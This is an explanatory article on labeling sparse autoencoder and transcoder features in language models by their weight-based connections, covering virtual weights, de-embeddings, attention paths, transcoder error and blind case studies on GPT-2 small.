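# Explaining features by their connections to other labeled features

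## What does it mean to explain a feature by its connections?

Explaining a feature by its connections is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in this field split a language model's internal activity into many units, called features, and try to label each one with a description of what it represents. Most of these labels come from reading text on which the feature is active (activation-example labels). A connection-based label comes from the words and already labeled features that activate the feature, and from the features and output words it affects.

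### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up an embedding for each token, a vector (a list of numbers) learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Larger models have many layers and much longer vectors, but the basic layout is the same.

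Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies them by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

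Attention and MLP layers both add their output to the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Two components many layers apart can be directly connected because the later one reads a sum that still contains the earlier one's output.

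### From neurons to features

Labeling single neurons works badly because one neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over several of them. This is possible because a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

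Polysemantic neurons are an even bigger problem when interpreting connections. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which can't be considered individually.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common way around the problem. It is a dictionary of features that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations at one point from a few active features. A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output. Both compute

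$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where x is the incoming vector, z is the list of feature activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic versions, training minimizes

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

For an SAE, the target y is x, and for a transcoder it is MLP(x). The second term penalizes activation, so most entries of z are zero on any given token. The dictionaries are much wider than the vectors they reconstruct. Shu and colleagues mention SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B with 32,000 and 128,000 features, which are 8 and 32 times the width of those vectors.

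Every feature in such a dictionary has two vectors. The encoder vector is the direction the feature reads. Its dot product with the incoming vector, plus a bias, determines how active the feature is. The decoder vector, scaled by that activation, is what the feature writes. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a feature as this pair, whereas earlier work usually identified it with the decoder vector alone. They do this because reading and writing are separate operations, and a feature can be easy to interpret on one side but hard to interpret on the other.

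Connections are easier to trace with a transcoder than with SAEs. The path from an SAE feature before an MLP layer to one after it runs through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces the whole layer, and its own features are the intermediate steps. However, it only approximates the MLP, so the traced connections leave out whatever it fails to capture. A cross-layer transcoder extends this approach with features that read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

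A transcoder's features seem no harder to understand than an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of the model Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The sample was small and limited to a single layer, and they judged the features by the text that activates them, a method that has its own problems.

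### Labels from activating text

The standard labeling pipeline goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Researchers run a large body of text through the model and save the passages that activate a unit most. They give these passages to a second language model, usually with the activation on each token, and ask for a short description of what the passages share. A prompt reprinted in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) includes the instruction "Focus on the common pattern across all examples". Researchers then score the description by how well it predicts the unit's activity on text.

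OpenAI had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 this way. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or higher, and the vast majority scored poorly. Researchers later applied the procedure to SAE features, and *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) still calls it the "workhorse" of feature labeling. Each model has 100,000 to 10 million features, too many for people to label by reading the passages themselves.

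The pipeline has two gaps, and OpenAI named both at the start. One is that text that appears whenever a feature is active may not be what activates it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest along various directions in the final layer of BERT, an older language model. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 of the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, and only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the top-scoring sentences for almost any direction will look alike, whether or not the model uses that direction. The samples are small and BERT coordinates are not SAE features, but *Descriptive Collision* also cites a finding that random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability scores.

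Even a good feature can be mislabeled, because attention moves information between positions. A feature may be active on one token because of a word much earlier in the sentence. Its activations show where it fired, but not what in the surrounding text caused it. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Insights* that explainer models given such passages often produce vague descriptions like "variety of words on variety of topics."

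The label also leaves out how the feature affects later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might raise the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences, and the activating text would look the same in both cases. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a similar problem with five coffee-related features in a single layer, whose similar descriptions give little idea of how their functions differ. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treated GPT-4's neuron explanations as causal claims and found that even the most confident ones had little or no causal efficacy. That failure rate may not carry over to sparse features, because the study used neurons labeled by a model that is now old. But labels for sparse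 features still omit downstream effects, since the basic pipeline doesn't examine them.

### A car detector and its wiring

Explaining features by their connections is older than the pipeline and comes from computer vision. Olah and colleagues spent years studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its neurons respond to patches of an image, and the weights from an earlier neuron to a later one form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. When the earlier neuron is active at a given position, a positive weight there excites the later neuron and a negative weight inhibits it.

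A neuron in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, detects cars. The photographs that activate it show cars with their wheels, windows, paintwork and usually a road, so we can't tell from the photographs which of these activate the neuron. Olah raises the same doubt in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides from 2020, about another neuron whose sample images all show dog heads. It could just as well be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads.

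The car neuron has weights from earlier neurons that detect windows and wheels. Windows excite it at the top of its patch, and wheels excite it at the bottom. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) found the same arrangement by generating, for each position, an image of what the combined weights there respond to. Someone who knows these weights therefore knows some of the parts and how they are arranged, and can predict that an image with the wheels above the windows should activate the neuron less. Ordinary car photographs would never test this prediction.

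The next layer has no pure car detector. The network instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs. Olah and colleagues interpret this as superposition, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Car photographs alone would not have suggested this. Someone who judged the car neuron only by the neurons it feeds might well have labeled it "dogs". Connections are informative when the units at both ends each have one meaning, which is a large part of why researchers studying language models examine connections between SAE or transcoder features rather than raw neurons.

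Researchers can test claims about a feature's connections by changing the weights. When Olah's team removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. They also set the weights of curve-detecting neurons by hand, following their interpretation of the circuit, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones. But they acknowledged that the learned curve detectors have many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Voss and colleagues generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the others contributed to the explanation.

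### Tokens and logits as fixed ends

A weight between two unlabeled units is just a number. Voss and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an analyst must name the stored values before the instructions make sense. Researchers could read the car neuron's weights because they already knew which earlier neurons detected windows and which detected wheels. But those labels needed support too, and at some point a label must be supported by evidence that doesn't depend on other labels.

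In an image network, the chain of explanations ends at the pixels. First-layer weights attach directly to red, green and blue values, so in Olah's phrase they are "contextualized automatically". In a language model, the chain ends at input tokens on one side and output logits on the other. Both correspond to vocabulary items that anyone can read, which Turner and colleagues call a "trivially interpretable basis". Dunefsky and colleagues looked for the tokens whose embeddings alone would most strongly activate one early feature in GPT-2 small. The top tokens were oglu, owsky, zyk, chenko and kowski, mostly endings of Polish and other European surnames, which were readable without any labeling. On the output side, a feature's decoder vector directly raises some logits and lowers others, and the affected tokens are just as readable.

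Features far from both the tokens and the logits are harder to explain. Their labels depend on the labels of features closer to the tokens or the logits, so an early mistake can cause errors in later labels.

### Connections in the weights, on one prompt, and over data

Researchers use the word "connection" for three different measurements, and a label has the limits of the measurement it is based on. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames feeds a later feature, and multiplying out the weights between them gives a strength of 0.5. This first measurement, called a virtual weight, is input-invariant, meaning it is the same whatever text the model reads. The second is the contribution on a particular prompt. If the surname feature has an activation of 4 on some token, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later feature there. The third is the average contribution over the data. If the surname feature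 has an activation of 4 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, its average contribution is 0.002.

The weights give the most general description and can be read without any input text. But they cover every pair of features, including pairs that are never active together, so a large virtual weight can connect two features that never interact in practice.

Measuring connections on one prompt avoids most misleading weights, because only active features contribute. According to Turner and colleagues, this was the original reason for working prompt by prompt. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build attribution graphs this way, using a simplified copy of the model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs for models that have transcoders. The graphs show the direct effect of each active feature and input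 token on every other feature and output logit. The drawback is that a finding from one prompt may not hold on others. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds that a Polish-surname feature activates a later feature on some sentence. This measurement cannot rule out that English surnames would activate the later feature too, or that on other sentences the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one is not.

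Averaging over a large body of text falls between the two. It plays down connections that the model rarely uses, but it loses which connection mattered on a given sentence. Unlike reading the weights, it also depends on the choice of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that one such average, from *Circuit Tracing*, often differs substantially from the raw weights, so a label based on it could change with the dataset.

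## How is a connection between two features computed from the weights?

The strength of a direct connection between two transcoder features is the dot product of the upstream feature's decoder vector and the downstream feature's encoder vector. Activity in the upstream feature raises the downstream feature's input if the two vectors point in similar directions, lowers it if they point in opposite directions, and has no direct effect if they are at right angles. This dot product is the virtual weight, which was 0.5 in the earlier Polish-surname example.

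Dunefsky and colleagues derived the connection between two features by working backwards from the downstream feature. Only some steps of the derivation are exact, and most of the method's limits come from the inexact ones.

### The derivation

Call the upstream feature i, with activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$. Call the downstream feature j, with encoder vector $e_j$ and bias $b_j$. If x is the vector that the downstream feature reads, its activation is

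$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

While the feature is active, the ReLU changes nothing and the bias is constant, so we only need to explain $e_j \cdot x$. If we ignore normalization for now, $x$ is the residual stream. Because the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier components, we can calculate each one's contribution to the dot product separately. An earlier MLP contributes $e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x')$, where $x'$ is that MLP's input.

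Next comes the approximation. The transcoder's output stands in for the MLP's output, and the transcoder's output is a weighted sum of decoder vectors plus a constant:

$$e_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x') \;\approx\; \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) \;+\; b_{\text{dec}} \cdot e_j .$$

Each term in the sum belongs to one upstream feature, so the contribution of feature i to feature j is

$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{input-invariant}} .$$

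The second factor is the virtual weight. One matrix multiplication computes all the virtual weights between two layers. The transcoders for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, so there are about 604 million virtual weights between any two layers and about 40 billion across all 66 pairs of layers.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University reached the same factorization at about the same time in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and called it "edge invariance". They explained that, given this invariance, if the main upstream contributor to a feature is active again on a different input, the feature will probably be active again too, unless features with negative connections to it have also become active.

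### A worked example

Three dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose two upstream features, A and B, have the decoder vectors (0.8, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0.2). A target feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (1, −0.5, 0.2) and a bias of −1. The virtual weights are

$$A:\; 0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.75$$

$$B:\; 0 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) + 0.2 \times 0.2 = -0.41$$

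So A excites the target and B inhibits it. Here is what happens on two different tokens:

| | Activation of A | Activation of B | From A | From B | Bias | Target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4 | 1 | 3.00 | −0.41 | −1 | 1.59 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.82 | −1 | −1.07 |

The target's activation is 1.59 on token 1. On token 2 its input is negative, so the ReLU sets its activation to zero. The connections are the same on both tokens. Adding what A and B write to the stream before taking the dot product gives the same result. On token 1 they write a total of (3.2, 1.3, 0.2), whose dot product with the encoder vector is 2.59, or 1.59 after the bias.

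Even when B is inactive, A's activation must exceed 1.33 to overcome the bias, so a positive virtual weight doesn't mean that the target fires whenever A does.

The size of a virtual weight also depends on a scaling convention. If we doubled A's decoder vector and halved its encoder vector and bias, the transcoder's output would stay the same. The virtual weight would rise to 1.5 and A's activation on token 1 would fall from 4 to 2, so the contribution would still be 3. Ranking upstream features by virtual weight therefore makes more sense if their decoder vectors have similar lengths. Ge's team capped these lengths at 1 after each training step.

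### Why SAEs around an MLP don't allow this

Suppose instead that the upstream feature belongs to an SAE on an MLP's input and the downstream feature to an SAE on the same MLP's output. The connection then runs through the MLP's neurons. A standard way to measure the contribution is to multiply the upstream activation by a slope, meaning how much the downstream feature changes per unit of the upstream one. For an active downstream feature, this is

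$$z_i \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i} = z_i \; e_j^{\top} W_2 \,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_1 x)\big)\, W_1 d_i ,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's two matrices and σ is its nonlinear function. The matrices and the two feature vectors never change. The factor in the middle holds the slope of every neuron at its current input, and that does change from token to token. Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that SAEs can describe an MLP's connections on a given input but not in general.

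A real MLP has thousands of neurons, but one is enough to show how the connection from one feature can depend on another. A neuron that computes ReLU(A + 3B − 3) is off when A is 1 and B is 0, so a small change in A has no effect. When A and B are both 1, the neuron is on, and increasing A raises its output by the same amount. The connection from A is therefore 0 on one token and 1 on another, depending on B.

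Transcoders also contain a ReLU, but Ge and colleagues explain why this isn't a problem. A transcoder's hidden units are its features, and sparse training makes them interpretable. A direct connection runs from the output of the upstream feature's ReLU to the input of the downstream feature's ReLU, so there is no nonlinear unit in between to interpret.

Connections between raw neurons can be computed the same way. In an MLP with ReLU neurons, each neuron has one input weight vector and one output weight vector, and taking dot products between these vectors across layers involves no approximation of the MLP. But the neurons are polysemantic, so their connections are hard to interpret. Transcoders only approximate the MLP, but their features can be labeled by people.

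The case against SAEs is weaker in practice than the formula suggests. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs around an MLP with an extra penalty on the slopes between them, so that each output feature would depend on only a few input features. They then lowered an input feature's activation by 1, a large change given that the median activation was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted the change in the output feature. Ordinary SAEs, trained without the penalty, gave fewer linear relationships. More importantly, the test changed only one feature at a time on a given input. The slope therefore describes a feature's effect on that token well, but it may differ on the next token, and labeling a feature from the weights requires a number that stays the same across inputs.

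### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. By the time a downstream feature reads the stream, the upstream feature may have written to it several times. *Circuit Tracing* therefore adds up the decoder vectors for all the layers in between:

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_i}^{\ell_j - 1} d_i^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_j ,$$

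where feature i reads at layer $\ell_i$ and feature j reads at layer $\ell_j$. The sum starts at the upstream feature's own layer and stops just before the downstream feature's layer, because an MLP reads the stream before its own output reaches it.

Suppose feature A writes (0.5, 0.1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.3, 0, 0) at layer 2. For a target in layer 3, the sum is (0.8, 0.1, 0) and the virtual weight is 0.75, as before. If A also writes (−1, 0, 0) at layer 3, that write comes too late to affect this target. A target in layer 4 with the same encoder vector would receive it and have a virtual weight of −0.25, so a cross-layer feature can excite one feature and inhibit another with the same encoder vector a layer later.

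The main advantage of this design is that it shortens chains of connections. For a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, graphs built with ordinary transcoders contained a path through seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in layer 1, which leaves fewer links to interpret. The downside is that the shorter graph can hide steps that the original model may actually take. It omits the interaction shown in the longer graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforce each other over the following layers.

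### Connections to tokens and logits

The same dot product works when one of the two vectors belongs to a token. A token's embedding is also something the model puts into the residual stream, so its dot product with an encoder vector measures how strongly that token would directly drive the feature. The list of these scores for the whole vocabulary is the de-embedding:

$$W_E^{\top} e_j ,$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one column per token.

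For GPT-2 small, this is a list of more than 50,000 scores. The Polish-surname feature comes from the transcoder for the model's first MLP, and the name endings that Dunefsky and colleagues found for it are the highest-scoring tokens in its de-embedding. The full list shows how the feature responds to tokens that a handful of example sentences might not contain.

A de-embedding is most informative for early features, because it covers only what comes straight from the current token. When the first MLP reads the stream, only the embeddings and one attention layer have written to it, though GPT-2's embeddings include a position vector that the de-embedding ignores. By the ninth layer's MLP, eight earlier MLPs and nine attention layers have also written to the stream. A high score doesn't guarantee that the feature will fire, since the bias and the other contributions also matter, as they did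 in the worked example.

On the output side, the dot products are between the feature's decoder vector and the columns of the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$d_i^{\top} W_U .$$

This is the logit projection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues start describing a feature from both lists, using one for what activates it and the other for what it promotes. To get the feature's direct effect on a token's logit in a real text, we multiply the score by the feature's activation. For a cross-layer feature, we sum the decoder vectors for all layers up to the last one.

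Only differences between the scores matter, since raising every logit by the same amount leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Unlike the de-embedding, the logit projection is usually most meaningful for late features, because the many layers after an early feature can use its output for something other than predicting the next token directly.

### Paths through an attention head

The connections so far stay at one token position, but the weights also determine part of what attention moves between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads, and a head does two separate jobs. It calculates attention scores, which determine how much the current position takes from each earlier one. It also multiplies whatever it takes by its output-value matrix, $W_{OV}$, which is the same for every input. If feature i is active at an earlier position s, its contribution to feature j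 at position t through one head is

$$\underbrace{a_{t,s}\; z_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \times \underbrace{e_j^{\top} W_{OV}\, d_i}_{\text{input-invariant}} ,$$

where $a_{t,s}$ is the attention score from t to s. Every pair of features thus has a separate virtual weight for each head between them, in addition to the one through the residual stream.

These weights can have different signs. Suppose a head's matrix moves the second entry of a vector into the first place and sets the other two to zero. The matrix turns B's decoder vector, (0, 0.9, 0.2), into (0.9, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 0.9 with the target's encoder vector. So B inhibits the target at the same position, with a weight of −0.41, and excites it at later positions through this head. On token 2 the target's input was −1.07. If B had an activation of 3 on an earlier token and the head gave that token an attention score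 of 0.8, B would add 0.8 × 3 × 0.9 = 2.16 to that input, and the target would fire. Labeling the target only as "inhibited by B" would be wrong on that sentence.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this on a real behavior, GPT-2 small's ability to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They ranked the features of the first MLP by their virtual weights to features of the second-to-last MLP, which earlier work had shown to be important for this behavior. The weights were computed through one attention head in the layer just before that MLP's layer. The top-ranked features had two-digit numbers among the highest tokens in their de-embeddings. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

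They then built a de-embedding for each late feature by summing the de-embeddings of its ten most strongly connected early features, weighted by the virtual weights through the head. Each of the three late features whose activations varied most across the 100 possible starting years was driven most strongly by the years for which it raised the logits of later years and lowered those of earlier years. However, the researchers knew which head to examine because they had first traced the computation on an actual prompt. With the weights alone, they would have had to consider every head in the model.

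### What input-invariance leaves out

The biggest omission is the attention scores. Ge and colleagues show that for any two features, one at the current position and one at an earlier position, the weights determine how much the pair adds to a head's raw score. But the model then converts the raw scores into shares that sum to 1, so the share one token gets depends on all the other tokens the head can attend to. Most researchers take the scores from the prompt they are studying. *Circuit Tracing* leaves attention out of its virtual weights altogether. The paper discusses computing a weight through every head but notes that this would help only if researchers understood where each head attends, and that it would still miss paths through several heads in a row.

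Normalization can let a component affect a target feature even when the direct connection between them is zero. Before each attention and MLP layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size, and the encoder vector is applied to this rescaled stream. On token 1 of the example, the stream was (3.2, 1.3, 0.2), which has a root-mean-square size of about 2. Dividing by that size reduces the dot product from 2.59 to 1.30, so the target's input after the bias is 0.30 instead of 1.59. Suppose another component adds (2, 4, 0) to the stream. This vector is at right angles to the target's encoder vector, so its direct connection to the target is exactly zero. But it increases the stream's size to about 4.3, which lowers the dot product after rescaling to 0.60. The target's input is then −0.40, and the target does not activate.

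Dunefsky et al. treat the rescaling in normalization as multiplication by a constant, which they estimate from the vectors before and after normalization. This works well for ranking direct contributions to a feature, because normalization scales them all by the same factor on any one token. That factor still affects whether the feature fires, because it doesn't scale the feature's bias.

Some papers use the term "virtual weight" for a number that already includes attention and normalization. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, it means the slope between two features on one prompt, with the attention scores and normalization factors frozen at their values for that prompt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues write this slope as

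$$d_i^{\top} J\, e_j ,$$

where the matrix J describes how the stream changes between the two features on that prompt. Without attention and normalization, J changes nothing and the formula reduces to the input-invariant dot product. With them, the number can be different on every prompt, even though it has the same name.

A virtual weight also covers only the direct path, so it misses effects that go through other features. Suppose a feature C, in a layer between A and the target, has a virtual weight of 0.5 from A, a bias of −1 and a virtual weight of −2.5 to the target. When A is at 1, C is inactive and has no effect. When A is at 4, C has an activation of 1 and subtracts 2.5 from the target's input, which more than cancels the 1.59 from the example (again ignoring normalization). Strong activity in A therefore switches the target off, even though A's direct weight to the target is 0.75.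 The weights in this chain are the same for every input, but whether C is active depends on the input, so A's total effect does too. Following such chains is possible in principle, but the number of paths grows quickly with each layer.

Finally, the weights don't show which pairs of features are never active together. Large virtual weights between such pairs are a form of interference.

### The transcoder's own error

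A transcoder only approximates its MLP, and the errors are not small. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. One with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. When the transcoder replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The test excluded cases where the original model was very confident, so the share is probably higher on ordinary text.

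Dunefsky and colleagues give an example of how this can distort a label. One GPT-2 feature fires on the word "caught" when it is a participle. Its activation was 19.97 on "He was caught" and 0.81 on "He caught the ball". When they replaced all earlier MLPs with transcoders, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00, so most of the distinction between the two uses was lost. A label built from the transcoders' weights would probably include the word "caught" but leave out the grammar.

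Even with low error, a transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the MLP's. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes one proposed remedy, Jacobian matching. The Jacobian is the table of slopes for how each output of a layer changes with each input, and Jacobian matching penalizes the transcoder in training when its slopes differ from the MLP's. Matching the slopes matters for virtual weights because an encoder vector in effect describes slopes, by specifying which changes in the stream would change the feature.

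Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked that claim on 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with worrying results. Some features were close copies of single MLP neurons, with nearly the same encoder and decoder vectors. These "neuron features" matched the MLP's slopes much better than the rest did. They also reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about a million features, 10,500 of the 11,500 neuron features had a close match in the second run, compared with about 1% of the other features. In a smaller transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9% of the other features had one.

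If a feature doesn't reappear in a second training run, its virtual weights may reflect that run more than the language model. Connections in late layers are more reliable, because neuron features make up more than half of all feature activations there. Neuron features are rare in early layers, which is a problem for connection-based labels because they start from early features, the ones closest to the tokens.

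The other features may still be meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well transcoders pick out specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in its top example, compared with almost none of the neurons. So a feature can be a good detector of something in the text even if its weights are a poor guide to how the model detects it.

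Evidence from a model with known internal structure is more encouraging. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a language model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. On this model, a transcoder had 3.8 times lower error than an SAE, and the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 52.6% higher. But this evidence has the same limitation, because the right answer in this model is a set of single neurons, which is also the part that transcoders seem to recover reliably in ordinary models.

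## Can a feature be understood without seeing the text that activates it?

For some features the answer is yes, if an expert does the work by hand. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what nine features of GPT-2 small respond to while keeping the activating text hidden from themselves. They settled on a guess for each feature and only then read the text. Five guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. They called these tests blind case studies. (The paper's main text gives the number as nine in one place and eight in another, but its appendix lists nine, two under the basic rules and seven under stricter ones.)

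### The rules

All nine features belong to the transcoder for layer 8, the ninth of the model's 12 layers (numbering starts at 0). The researchers chose this layer partly by guesswork. They wanted fairly abstract features, but not ones so late in the model that they mostly predict the next token. They picked the individual features at random.

The rules let the researchers find the prompts on which a feature was most active, but not read any of the tokens. They knew a prompt only by its number in the dataset, and a token only by its position. They could still measure activations on these prompts and trace which earlier features contributed to the one they were studying. They could also use anything computed from the weights alone, including virtual weights and de-embeddings (the lists of tokens that most directly drive a feature).

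Hiding the text was meant to prevent confirmation bias. A researcher who has already read twenty passages in which a feature is active on semicolons in citations will probably look for connections related to citations and stop once they find some. They may miss connections that reveal something else about the feature. Knowing the answer can also make a bad method look good. If the method turns up spurious connections, a researcher who knows what the feature does will dismiss them as irrelevant, whereas in a blind study those connections would lead to a wrong guess.

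### Searching backwards

A layer 8 feature can receive contributions from eight earlier transcoders with 24,576 features each, at its own token position and every earlier one. Most of these features are inactive on any given token, but there are still far too many possible chains to check. The researchers therefore used a greedy search, which keeps only the strongest candidates at each step.

If the search keeps five chains at each step, it first finds the five features that contributed most to the target feature on the chosen prompt. It then finds the five largest contributors to each of those, which gives 25 chains of three features. It keeps the five strongest chains before going back another step. For contributions from earlier tokens, it uses the attention scores from the prompt. The remaining chains form a small graph that shows which features at which positions made the target active.

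The search drops any contributor just below the cutoff, so it can miss many small contributors that together matter a lot. For this reason, it failed to capture all the behavior of the "caught" feature from the previous section, which was the subject of another blind study.

### The citation feature

Feature 355 had an activation of 11.91 on token 37 of example 5701. The search found contributions from that token and from tokens 31, 35 and 36. To find out what a contributing layer 0 feature represents, the researchers read its de-embedding. A layer 6 feature is too far from the tokens for that, so they read the de-embeddings of the layer 0 features with the largest virtual weights to it.

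| Token position | Contributing feature | What the researchers found | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Layer 0, no. 10109 | Top token: ( | Opening bracket |
| 35 | Layer 6, no. 21046 | Strongest layer 0 connections come from two features, one for kowski, chenko and owicz, the other for Burnett, Hawkins and Johnston | Surname |
| 36 | Layer 0, no. 13196 | Top tokens: 1973, 1971, 1967, 1966 | Year |
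| 37 | Layer 0, nos. 16632 and 9188 | Top tokens: variants of the semicolon | Semicolon |
| 37 | Layer 6, no. 11831 | Strongest layer 0 connections include the same two semicolon features | Semicolon |

The hidden text therefore had an opening bracket, three unknown tokens, something to do with a surname, a year and a semicolon. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They traced a second hidden prompt and found a similar pattern, along with a small contribution from a layer 0 feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Retrieved", "Neuroscience" and "Springer" (an academic publisher).

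They then read the feature's top examples, which were indeed semicolons in citations. Token 37 of example 5701 was the semicolon in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

That is an impressive result for a feature in the ninth layer, but it has some gaps. In the revealed text, the token just before the year is a comma, so the "surname" feature at position 35 was active on the comma after the name rather than the name itself. Its connections correctly pointed to surnames but didn't show exactly where the feature fires.

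The guess was also too narrow. At weaker activations, feature 355 fires on semicolons in other bracketed phrases as well as in citations. The researchers thought that tracing some prompts with lower activation might have shown them this. They had started from the prompts with the highest activation, which the standard labeling pipeline also relies on, so hiding the text did not remove this bias.

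No single connection in the first graph stood for "citation". The researchers had to recognize the pattern, which is easy for people who read academic papers every day. A pattern from tax law or Cyrillic typography would presumably have been much harder.

### The restricted studies

The basic rules don't prevent a researcher from recovering much of the hidden text. Features in the first MLP layer tend to respond to a single token, so a researcher who checks which of them are active at a position and reads their de-embeddings can often tell which token is there. In the citation study, layer 0 features revealed the opening bracket, the year and the semicolon. If a researcher did this at every position, the study would mostly test how well people can guess a feature from its activating text.

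Dunefsky and colleagues closed the loophole with what they called restricted blind case studies, in which the researcher may not use any prompt-specific information about layer 0 features. The researcher may still see that a certain layer 6 feature contributed on a hidden prompt and look up that feature's virtual weights from layer 0, but may not see which layer 0 features were active.

Applying the stricter rule to feature 355 gives an idea of how much harder this is. We would still know about the semicolon and the surname, because the weights into layer 6 feature 11831 reveal them. We would lose the year and the opening bracket, which the researchers got from layer 0 features active on the prompt, and the clue about Springer and Neuroscience. That leaves a semicolon shortly after a surname, which could just as well come from a list of names. Other features in the middle layers might have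 supplied the missing parts, but the researchers would have had to find them.

Seven of the nine studies were restricted and only two used the basic rules, so at least three of the five correct guesses came from restricted studies. Those guesses are better evidence for the method than the citation feature, the example the paper describes in full, because the researchers couldn't have made them simply by reading the prompt through layer 0.

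The team also reported a clear failure with a feature that fires on economic statistics, which they did not identify until they read its top examples. This may be because economic text has no fixed sequence of tokens like the one in a citation. Its numbers, percentages and ordinary words all appear in many other kinds of text.

### How much depended on the hidden prompts?

Even in the restricted studies, the researchers used hidden prompts to decide which connections to look at, and the weights to interpret what they found. Without the prompts, they would have had to start from the largest virtual weights into a feature and hope these were the ones the model uses.

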